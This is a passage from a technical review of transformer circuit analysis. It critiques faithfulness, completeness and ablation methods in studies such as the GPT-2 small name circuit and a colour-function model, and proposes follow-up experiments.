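| Task | Role of position | Role of token identity | Role of MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (Tang and colleagues) | decides which colour matches | links a symbol to its other occurrences | not analyzed |
| Variables and sums (Exoo and colleagues) | finds the operands and links numbers to variables | matches a variable with its assignment | add the numbers |
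| Algebra (Todd and colleagues) | separates the two factors from the answer | matches the question with earlier facts | not the target of the main interventions |
| Names (Adhikari) | helps the heads specialize | reveals which name is repeated | absent from the model |

All four models use both position and identity, but they differ in which one the final lookup depends on. In the addition model, position only determines where the heads read, and the lookup matches two copies of a variable's name. The name model can partly do without position, since a version Adhikari trained without position vectors still reached about 70%. A colour model without position vectors could not tell A S B from B S A.

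Order also doesn't matter in addition, so the MLP can work from a sum of two vectors that no longer encodes which number came first. Tang and colleagues' model must preserve order, because "third, first, third" and "first, third, first" give different answers.

The MLP right after the colour model's RHS-Scanner Head, and before its Output Head, might compare the two positions that the RHS-Scanner Head brings to the decoder. It could subtract one position from the other, much as the addition model's MLP adds two numbers. Ablating only this MLP while recording the Output Head's attention would be an easy test.

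### High accuracy without the general rule

A model can solve new combinations without using the rule that defines them. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found an example in a transformer with three encoder layers and three decoder layers. They trained it from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

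Kumon and Yanaka looked for a subnetwork that generalizes better than the whole model by training a mask that switches off individual weights, rather than by tracing connections between heads.

| Task and new position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical forms, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
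| Logical forms, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the activations, so that no linear classifier could recover it. When they erased all information about which words form a phrase, the subnetwork's accuracy fell to almost zero. But when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, the subnetwork still got a good share of the sentences with such phrases right. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on a non-compositional solution, which it had mostly learned within the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data.

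The main doubt about this study is that its masks were trained on part of the generalization set. The search could therefore have learned something from sentences the original model had never seen, especially as it could choose which half or so of the weights to keep. The poor results for subjects make this less worrying, because a mask that could teach the network anything should have done better there. The check on the erasure is also rather lenient, because it counts only sentences in which a classifier labels every word correctly. The classifier scored 0% for almost all settings, but it could still have labelled many individual words correctly.

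Training data seem to have a large influence on which kind of solution a network learns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers of GPT-2 small's size on patterns of the form ABA or ABB. After "cup tree tree", for example, the prompt "sun lake" should continue with "lake". They averaged the activations at the example's third token over many prompts of each type, which gave one vector $\hat e_{ABA}$ and one $\hat e_{ABB}$. On a new ABA prompt, they replaced the activation $z$ at that token, in every layer, with

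$$z - \hat e_{ABA} + \hat e_{ABB},$$

and did the reverse on ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer for the opposite rule. A high rate means that the model represents the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the particular words.

The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With few examples, the models also failed on new prompts, so a low flip rate is expected. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and only two rules did generalize, but their flip rate was 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy, and much longer training eventually raised it. With ten rules, the flip rate was 95% at the same accuracy. In another experiment, each token appeared in only one role during training. Accuracy on similar prompts stayed near the maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero, and models with a small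 vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

The colour task was favourable in this respect because its symbols change roles between episodes and it has many more than two rules, although its vocabulary is tiny. It is unknown whether Li and Webb's thresholds carry over, since the tasks and models differ.

They also found that architecture mattered much less than data. The flip rate was still 100% in transformers whose queries, keys and values shared weights, and in transformers that did not share weights across positions. Even networks made only of MLPs developed the same signs of a general rule. Explaining compositional behaviour through attention heads therefore describes one way to implement it, and a different network could use other components.

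### An index of modularity

Finding circuits takes a lot of work for each model, so a single number that predicted compositional generalization would be useful. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the Compositional Modularity Index, which uses activation patching to measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. In the colour task, for example, replacing A with D in the question should have a similar effect whichever function and other arguments appear with it.

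They report a correlation of 0.94 between the index and accuracy on new combinations, for four transformer architectures on two benchmarks, SCAN and COGS. One data point per architecture on each benchmark would give eight points and a p-value of about 0.0005. Their reported p-value is below one in a million, which would need at least 14 points by the usual formula, so the correlation probably pools several runs, layers or checkpoints of the same architectures. Such points aren't independent, which makes the p-value hard to interpret. With only four architectures, other differences between them could also explain much of the relationship.

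Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also prove a bound. If the index on the training data is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$, then, for some constant $C$,

$$\text{gap on new combinations} \le \text{ordinary test gap} + C(1 - \mathcal{M}_0) + \text{statistical terms}.$$

The usefulness of this limit depends on $C$. With an index of 0.9 and $C = 1$, the extra loss of accuracy is at most 10 percentage points. With $C = 10$, the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than that anyway.

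An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a related measure, the degree to which combining two expressions corresponds to a fixed operation on their internal representations. However, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that on questions that require a model to combine two memorized facts, high accuracy on unseen cases and a particular reasoning path can each occur without the other, depending on the training data. Any index that tracks internal structure could therefore be high in a model that fails on new combinations, or low in one that succeeds. The index is promising for comparing similar models, but the evidence doesn't yet justify using it in place of tests on new combinations.

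### Pointers in large language models

Large language models have to solve a version of the colour task's lookup problem whenever they track which things in a text belong together. Researchers call this binding. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to retrieve Ann. One way is to use position as a pointer, by locating pie in the second pair and then retrieving the person from that pair.

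Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts to distinguish this method from two others. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

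| What the copied activation encodes | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| position: the second pair | jam |
| the name in the question: Ann | ale |
| a direct pointer to the answer: pie | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three signals in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 pairs or larger groups, position was decisive near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The positional signal was diffuse there, and models often chose an item near the correct one. A causal model combining all three signals had 95% agreement with the language models' predictions.

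Two later papers examine similar signals in queries and keys, which the colour model's Output Head also uses to make its match. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates separate subspaces for a group's order and an item's identity, and intervenes on each. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies prompts in which two boxes swap their contents, so the model must update a binding. The circuits it finds preserve much of the full model's performance, but they may omit redundant or backup components, and the task allows only one swap.

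These results about binding in language models are measured, but their similarity to the colour circuit is an analogy. In both cases, changing a positional signal can redirect retrieval from one item to another. However, the language models' pointer counts groups of words, while the colour model's encodes a symbol's place in a short expression. None of these binding studies tests whether a language model derives such a pointer by comparing two positions, as Tang and colleagues propose for the function's definition.

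Two models can solve nearly the same task with different circuits. Li and Webb based their ABA and ABB task on one that Yang and colleagues used in 2025 to study pretrained language models. The small transformers developed similar heads for recognizing the rule, but they applied it by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidates, whereas the pretrained models used separate induction and retrieval heads.

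The analogy suggests testing whether the colour model's pointer also becomes diffuse in the middle of a longer list. If it does, errors should cluster around the middle arguments, and the model should tend to pick a neighbouring argument instead of the correct one. Functions with two arguments are too short to show this, but Tang and colleagues' second model handles up to five and could be used for the test.

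## Measuring whether a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit can omit something the model uses even if every head in the circuit passes its own tests. Wang and colleagues therefore judged their GPT-2 small circuit as a whole, by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary for the task.

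### Three criteria and two parallel circuits

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit within it. $F(C)$ is the average score on the task after ablating every component outside $C$. For the name task, the score is the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It is complete if it stays similar to the model when both lose the same components, so that for every subset $K$ of $C$ the incompleteness score

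$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. When $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness score again, so a complete circuit is always faithful. A circuit is minimal if every component $v$ makes a difference in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$ of the circuit's other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and succeeds if either works.

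| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | yes | no | yes |
| $C_2$ | yes | no | yes |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $C_1$, $C_2$ and an idle head | yes | yes | no |

$C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it omits $C_2$. Removing $K = C_1$ exposes the omission, because nothing is left of the proposed circuit and the model still succeeds with $C_2$. A measure of sufficiency, such as the average unexplained effect, would not detect the omission.

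Minimality also depends on $K$. If we remove only a head of $C_1$ from the combined circuit, $C_2$ compensates and the head looks unnecessary. But if we remove $C_2$ first, removing that head breaks the circuit.

### The 26 heads of GPT-2 small

With only the circuit's 26 heads intact, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original.

Wang and colleagues ablated only heads, so this figure applies with all the MLPs intact. They had found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. Their study therefore only weakly supports Tang and colleagues' decision to leave out the MLPs.

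A full test of completeness would have meant checking about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search that built up $K$ one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested the circuit was complete. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain them.

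They also tested a naive circuit with half as many heads as the 26-head circuit, leaving out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the whole model's, so it would beat the 26-head circuit on faithfulness alone. It did much worse when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, because the model then kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The worst case can therefore prove that a circuit is missing something, but it is a poor way to compare two incomplete circuits.

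All 26 heads passed the minimality test, although the threshold was low. For each head, there was a set $K$ such that removing the head along with $K$, rather than $K$ alone, changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04.

### The criteria applied to the colour circuit

Tang and colleagues require their "minimal sufficient circuit" to account for the behaviour on its own and each head in it to have a unique role. In the preprint's introduction, they had claimed to trace "the minimal circuit responsible for the model's behavior".

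A circuit is faithful, roughly, if it can account for the behaviour on its own. A direct test would keep the six named heads, ablate the other 42 and measure accuracy on the test episodes. The article's text reports neither this accuracy nor the accuracy after ablating the six heads together. The closest experiment ablated every encoder head except the two retrieval heads, but it measured whether a position index survived, not accuracy.

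The six heads might well fail the direct test, because the Primitive-Retrieval Head depends on first-layer heads that the circuit doesn't include. Restoring heads one at a time until accuracy recovers is a practical way to look for the missing ones, but it could overlook heads that help only in combination.

The requirement of a unique role differs from minimality as Wang and colleagues define it. In the example of two parallel circuits, the requirement would keep $C_1$ and discard $C_2$, so it produces an incomplete circuit whenever the model has duplicates, as the colour model does. Let $K$ be the Output Head alone. According to Tang and colleagues, the whole model loses no significant performance when $K$ is removed. The six-head circuit has no other head in the decoder's last layer, so its performance without $K$ should drop to about chance, which would put the incompleteness score near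 its maximum. Adding the six similar heads would probably help, because they include Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3, which are in that layer.

Leaving out duplicates is a reasonable way to make the account easy to follow, but it means the six heads describe one route to the answer and not everything the model does. A full test of completeness would take little compute here. Six heads have only 64 subsets and twelve have 4,096, so every subset could be tested rather than a sample.

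Most of the search used the Output Head's attention accuracy as its score. This is a weaker measure than output accuracy because it leaves out everything after the head's attention. The two scores diverged in the position swap, where the head's attention moved to the wrong colour but the model still answered correctly 76% of the time.

Attention accuracy is also measured one colour at a time. If the head picks the right token 90% of the time at each of three steps, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. The tests of the keys used clean queries, so they never combined reduced keys with reduced queries. Keys that work well enough with a clean query may not work with one that is slightly off.

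### Choices behind a faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a simple ratio of two logit differences. Later work usually also subtracts the score of an empty circuit, in which every component under study has a replacement value:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose the colour model picks the right colour 95% of the time, a circuit 56% of the time, and an empty circuit, which picks at random from six colours, 17% of the time. The simple ratio is 59%, but $f(C)$ is only 50%.

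Faithfulness also depends heavily on the ablation method, including the choice of replacement values, as Miller and colleagues showed in 2024. Zhang and colleagues note this finding, and their own results for the name task illustrate it. They scored the manual circuit and three automated ones using mean ablation, resample ablation, and Li and Janson's optimal ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
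|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. With mean ablation, the circuit from Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep, exceeds the model's separation by almost half. This is poor faithfulness despite the high score. The ranking of the circuits also depends on the ablation method. ACDC clearly beats the manual circuit with resampling but narrowly loses to it with optimal ablation. EAP-IG and Edge Pruning do well with resampling partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuits that reached 0.85 with resampling on validation prompts.

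Even with the same ablation, the faithfulness score can depend on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, the circuit has 2 on both, and an empty circuit has 0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Neither average shows that the circuit's logit difference is far from the model's on both prompts.

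Researchers can also build a circuit from nodes, which are whole components, or from edges, which are connections between components. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared node and edge circuits in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. Each prompt asked a factual question with nine possible answers, and some began with a sentence that mentioned a misleading number in connection with a slot machine. The score was the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the misleading number.

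For each method, Owusu and colleagues ranked the nodes or edges by attribution patching, kept the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and computed $f$ each time. They then took the area under the curve, as in the circuit discovery benchmark MIB. The ranges below cover all four models, with both high and low misleading numbers.

| Ranking | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.361–0.671 | 0.840–0.958 |
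| With averaged gradients | 0.602–0.714 | 0.915–0.971 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that edges recover the effect more faithfully than nodes. The advantage is large and consistent, but the area under the curve has weaknesses as a summary. If the horizontal axis is the fraction kept, half the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the model, while circuits with less than 5% contribute at most 0.05. The same fraction also isn't comparable between nodes and edges, since 10% of the edges may touch most of the components. Finally, Owusu and colleagues set every value above 1 to 1 before computing the area, so a circuit that overshoots counts as perfect.

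MIB also separates the search for components that improve performance from the search for components with any influence, including a harmful one. The naive circuit in GPT-2 small left out the heads that lower the right name's score, which would be sensible in the first search but a mistake in the second.

For the colour circuit, a node-based test would keep all connections among the six heads, including any that Tang and colleagues don't describe. An edge-based test would be stricter because it would keep only the connections they describe.

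### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

A circuit should explain a model's failures as well as its successes, and Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict a failure. On their account, GPT-2 small looks for the name that occurs twice and avoids it, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence and 0.4% when the sentence repeated the already duplicated name. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

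Zhang and colleagues examined errors that occur without any such manipulation. They measured how often a circuit $C$ gives the same answer as the model $M$, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(C = M \mid M \text{ right}), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(C = M \mid M \text{ wrong}).$$

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. With mean ablation, the four circuits in the faithfulness table reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they usually chose the correct name where the model chose the wrong one.

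The rarity of errors in the search examples seems to explain only part of the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors. ACDC and EAP-IG both try to match the model's full output, but errors made up only about 1% of their examples for the name task. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gap also appeared on a set of difficult science questions, where the language model Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

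Small margins are a better explanation for some tasks. A model's wrong answers often lead the alternatives only slightly, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with right answers that had equally small margins. For a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B, agreement with the model on right answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7% in the matched sample, below the 54.9% for errors. On the name task, however, the gap between right answers and errors remained in every configuration, so those circuits must be missing something that matters particularly when the model is wrong.

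Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the manual circuit. The final extension restored 63 head outputs at particular token positions. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 14.22% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.11% | 98.93% |
| With a constant shift towards the repeated name | 20.44% | 98.93% |

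The selected additions reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.33% and 41.33% of the errors, with a median of 29.33%. So we would expect about a quarter of the improvement from adding almost any set of this many heads, and the rest depends on which heads Zhang and colleagues chose.

Zhang and colleagues also traced how the added heads produce the wrong answers. Some of them change the output of the heads that normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When they patched only this change into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The object in the sentence was also involved, although it plays no part in choosing the name in the original account. For a prompt ending in "gave a bone to", for example, they left the prompt unchanged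 but gave the added heads the input those heads would have received from "gave a snack to". This kind of substitution restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts.

A separate route runs through five heads in the first layer, which change the keys that later heads use to find the right name. Patching in the changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since the counts for the two routes, 120 and 35, add up to 155, at least 18 errors can arise through either route alone.

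This is strong evidence that the 26 heads leave out computations that affect the model's choices. But reproducing errors can't confirm a circuit, because a different mechanism may give the same wrong answer, especially when only two answers are possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

On the colour task, a more demanding test would check whether the circuit reproduces the model's exact wrong answers. If the 94% accuracy counts whole answers, the model gets about 120 of the 2,000 test episodes wrong. The idealized algorithm of unbinding, rebinding and producing always gives the right answer, so it explains none of these errors. The six heads with their real weights might still reproduce some, for example where the Output Head attends to the wrong colour. An answer can be any sequence of up to five colours, so the circuit would rarely match an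 exact wrong answer by chance.

### Comparing a circuit with random heads

Ablating a proposed circuit often lowers performance, but ablating other heads might do the same. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) controls for this by also ablating random heads from the same layers. The test measured induction in language models with about a billion active parameters, including Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. Each of 2,000 sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A B, and ended with a second A, after which the model should predict B.

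Xu selected the heads that attended from the second A to the earlier B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would, and set their outputs to zero. Three heads in each of the two models met this threshold. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from each layer.

| Model | Intact | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
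| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |

Xu concludes that the selected heads are necessary for induction in both models. In OLMo 1B, removing them reduced the number of correct predictions from 20 to 1, while removing random heads raised it to 44. The relative difference is clear, but both models almost never solved the task even before any heads were removed.

The control is also unstable. In an appendix, Xu repeated it for larger sets of heads, with nine random draws per model. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu couldn't find the reason. Zero ablation may contribute, since it can push later components into unusual states. In OLMo 1B, the nine results ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%, all well above the 0.05% for the selected heads. The evidence is therefore better for OLMo 1B than for Pythia 1B, despite OLMo's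 lower starting accuracy. Xu considers a single draw adequate when its effect is small, but one draw isn't enough to estimate how much the effect varies.

Xu got a cleaner result with a much smaller transformer, which had 51 million parameters and was trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four selected heads lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 84.7%. Removing any one of the selected heads alone left accuracy at 59.6% or higher, so the remaining three partly compensate for the missing one.

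A circuit can matter more than random heads and still be very incomplete. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads also reduced induction to 0%, and none of them belongs to the three-head circuit. Xu's control tests whether a set of heads matters more than neighbouring heads, but it can't detect necessary heads outside that set.

Which heads a search finds also depends on the training run. Xu trained the small model six times from different random starting points. In one copy, all the selected heads were in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three layers. The selection seems to have missed some heads, too. When Xu removed the first copy's four heads from a second copy, where the search had not selected them, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 25.1%. (A figure caption in the same paper describes such swaps as having no effect, which contradicts this result.)

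Comparisons with random circuits can become formal statistical tests. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Shi and colleagues, who developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in it, and whether it is minimal. A simple version uses ranks. If a circuit has a larger effect than all of $n$ random sets, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

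With Xu's nine draws, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the difference.

The colour model would allow far more comparisons. Its six named heads are one from the encoder's first layer, three from the second, and one from each cross-attention block of the decoder. Picking the same number of other heads from each of these places gives 3,430 possible sets. A researcher could test every set twice, once with only those heads removed and once with only those heads intact. Many of the sets would include heads that Tang and colleagues describe as similar to the named ones. Excluding such heads leaves 600 sets, which would make a fairer control for whether the six matter more than unrelated heads.

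## What finding the components leaves undecided about the mechanism

A set of heads can matter far more than any random set even when we don't know what those heads do. Claims about a circuit come at three levels: that certain components matter, that they carry certain information, and that they compute a certain algorithm. Evidence for one level doesn't automatically support the others. For example, a head may carry information that nothing uses, and two networks may use the same information in different ways.

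### Three claims about the colour circuit

| Claim | Supporting experiments | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| These heads matter | direct logit attribution, path patching, ablation | what the MLPs contribute |
| They carry positions | clusters, their loss after ablation, the position swap | whether the model needs the function symbol's position or only its identity |
| They turn positions into places and match the places | the position swap, for the match | how two positions become one place |

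The evidence for the first claim is good but narrow, because most of it concerns the Output Head's attention rather than the model's answer, which stays correct when any single head is removed.

The second claim is less certain for the function symbol, because the Function-Retrieval Head copies both the symbol's identity and its position. Ablating the head removes both, so the loss of the clusters doesn't show which one the model needed.

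The position swap supports part of the third claim, because it shows that the preprint's pseudocode doesn't literally describe the model's last step, even though the pseudocode gives the right answer in every episode. If the model looked up a symbol before its colour, as the pseudocode does, the Output Head's first query in the running episode would encode B, and so would the key at blue. Swapping the positions of A and B would leave both identities unchanged, so with frozen queries the head would still attend to blue. Its attention moved to red instead, so matching by place describes the last step better.

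The preprint and the journal version of the study differ in how firmly they state the algorithm. In the preprint's abstract, Tang and colleagues say they formalized the circuit's operation "using a program-like description". The journal version's abstract omits this phrase, and the article introduces the algorithm as one the model "appears to implement".

### The missing MLPs

Tang and colleagues left out the MLPs, citing Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. But that model could do without any one of the MLPs after the first, but not without all of them. Two heads that carry the same information produce this pattern too, even when the information matters, so the pattern doesn't show that the MLPs are unimportant. Wang and colleagues left a more precise investigation of the MLPs to future work.

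The comparison is also weak because GPT-2 small has eleven MLPs after the first, which may be able to replace one another, while the colour model has four in total. Three lie between named heads: one between the Question-Broadcast Head and the encoder's second layer, one between that layer's heads and the decoder, and one between the RHS-Scanner Head and the Output Head. The fourth comes after the Output Head.

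Four MLPs have only 16 subsets, so a researcher could ablate every subset and measure accuracy. If accuracy stayed near 94% with all four ablated, the attention heads would be enough to do the task. A large drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because even mean ablation can change the scale of the residual stream, which later heads may depend on.

A second experiment would deal with this. It replaces each MLP $m$ with the linear map that best imitates it on ordinary episodes:

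$$(W, b) = \arg\min_{W, b} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(x) - Wx - b \rVert^2.$$

A linear map can pass information on, rotate it or amplify it, but it can't multiply two quantities or apply a threshold. If the model still works when four linear maps replace the MLPs, the MLPs do nothing essential that a linear step couldn't do. If it fails when a linear map replaces one particular MLP, that MLP probably performs a non-linear computation that the circuit leaves out. The fit should be checked at the tokens the circuit uses, since a map can match most of an MLP's output and still miss a small part that matters.

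### How two positions become one place

In the running episode, the model has to work out that D is third in `B S D` from two positions, 19 for D and 18 for S. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that it compares them. They show that ablating either retrieval head degrades the index-on-LHS, as would happen if the model subtracted one position from the other. But the same would happen under any rule that needs both positions. The model might use only their order, or it might have memorized which pairs of positions go with "third" and which with "first".

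Whether attention heads could subtract without an MLP depends on how the model encodes positions. It represents position $t$ by pairs of values $\sin \omega t$ and $\cos \omega t$ at 64 frequencies $\omega$. With its attention weights and the LayerNorm scale held fixed, a head is linear. From positions $a$ and $b$, the heads can therefore deliver only a sum $f(a) + g(b)$. An exact encoding of the difference needs products:

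$$\sin \omega(a - b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b - \cos \omega a \sin \omega b.$$

An MLP could approximate these products. There is also a shortcut that requires only subtraction:

$$\sin \omega a - \sin \omega b = 2 \cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2} \, \sin\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}.$$

For neighbouring positions, $\sin\omega a - \sin\omega b$ has the same sign as $a - b$ as long as $\omega(a+b)/2$ stays below $\pi/2$. One of the model's frequencies is close to 0.02, and the task limits prompts to 60 tokens, so the condition always holds at that frequency. For D and S the difference is $\sin 0.38 - \sin 0.36 \approx 0.019$. For B at position 17 it is $\sin 0.34 - \sin 0.36 \approx -0.019$. The signal shrinks to about 0.008 at the end of the longest prompts, but a head could combine several frequencies to even it out.

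The RHS-Scanner Head could perform the subtraction, as the caption claims, because its value matrix could read the two positions with opposite signs. The encoder's second MLP or the decoder's first MLP could also perform it, and the published experiments don't favour any of the three.

An experiment could decide between these options by changing the two positions independently. Let $q(a, b)$ be the Output Head's query when the retrieval heads deliver positions $a$ and $b$. With the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales fixed, a researcher would compute

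$$\Delta = q(a, b) - q(a', b) - q(a, b') + q(a', b').$$

If only linear steps combine the positions, $q$ is a sum of one term per position, and $\Delta$ is zero for every choice of positions. If $\Delta$ is clearly nonzero, an MLP must help combine them. Replacing the two candidate MLPs with linear maps, one at a time, would then show which.

The same edits would help identify the rule. Changing D's position to 17 while S stays at 18 should turn "third" into "first" under any of the three accounts. Changing it to 22 would distinguish two of them, because a rule based on order would still give "third", while a rule that recognizes only the differences +1 and −1 would have no clear answer. To test for memorized pairs, one could train a copy of the model on episodes in which no definition starts at token 30, then test it on definitions that do. A memorized table would have no entry for the new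 pairs of positions.

Wang and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-2 small. Some of its heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and they suspected that these heads signal the distance between the name's two occurrences. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance, and the average logit difference hardly changed (3.57 compared with 3.56). The signal therefore doesn't seem to depend on absolute position. A similar result would be useful for the colour model, but it wouldn't show how the network computes the distance. Wang and colleagues say they don't have a complete answer to that for GPT-2 small.

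### An interchange test on the running episode

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network computes an algorithm. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the researcher first writes the algorithm as a graph of variables and maps the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

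The usual test is an interchange intervention. It takes a base episode $b$ and a source episode $s$, and copies the activations $H$ that supposedly represent a variable $V$ from the source run into the base run. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network $M$ then gives the same answer as the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ after the corresponding change:

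$$\text{IIA} = P\big[M(b;\, H \leftarrow H(s)) = \mathcal{A}(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\big].$$

With the running episode as the base, a suitable source is:

`D S A | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=blue blue pink`

The function's places are first, first, third, so the answer is pink pink red. The algorithm has two variables that we can exchange: the function's places and the places of the question's symbols.

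| Run | Function's places | Question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | third, first, third | A S B | blue red blue |
| source | first, first, third | D S A | pink pink red |
| base with the source's function | first, first, third | A S B | red red blue |
| base with the source's question | third, first, third | D S A | red pink red |

One would exchange the function by replacing what the RHS-Scanner Head writes at each step of the base run with what it writes in the source run. One would exchange the question by replacing the Question-Broadcast Head's output at the support-set symbols, which have the same positions in both prompts, while keeping the queries frozen. Both edits should include the heads that work similarly, because they would otherwise keep supplying the base run's values.

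The four answers all differ, so a correct result is hard to get by accident. For example, if the RHS-Scanner Head also passed on the colours it reads and the Output Head used them, the first exchange might produce pink or blue instead of the red the algorithm predicts.

The position swap is a special case of the second exchange. The Question-Broadcast Head is in the first layer, so giving A the third token's position vector produces the value A would have in the question `B S A`. The swap is therefore equivalent to an interchange with an episode that has this question and the same support set. Its interchange intervention accuracy is still unknown.

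*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also does not establish where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion, assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm. This matters for the blue at position 22, which has to carry "first" for the definition and "third" for the question. Repeating the second exchange without freezing the queries would test whether the network represents these two places separately. If it does, only the question's place should change.

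### Causal scrubbing

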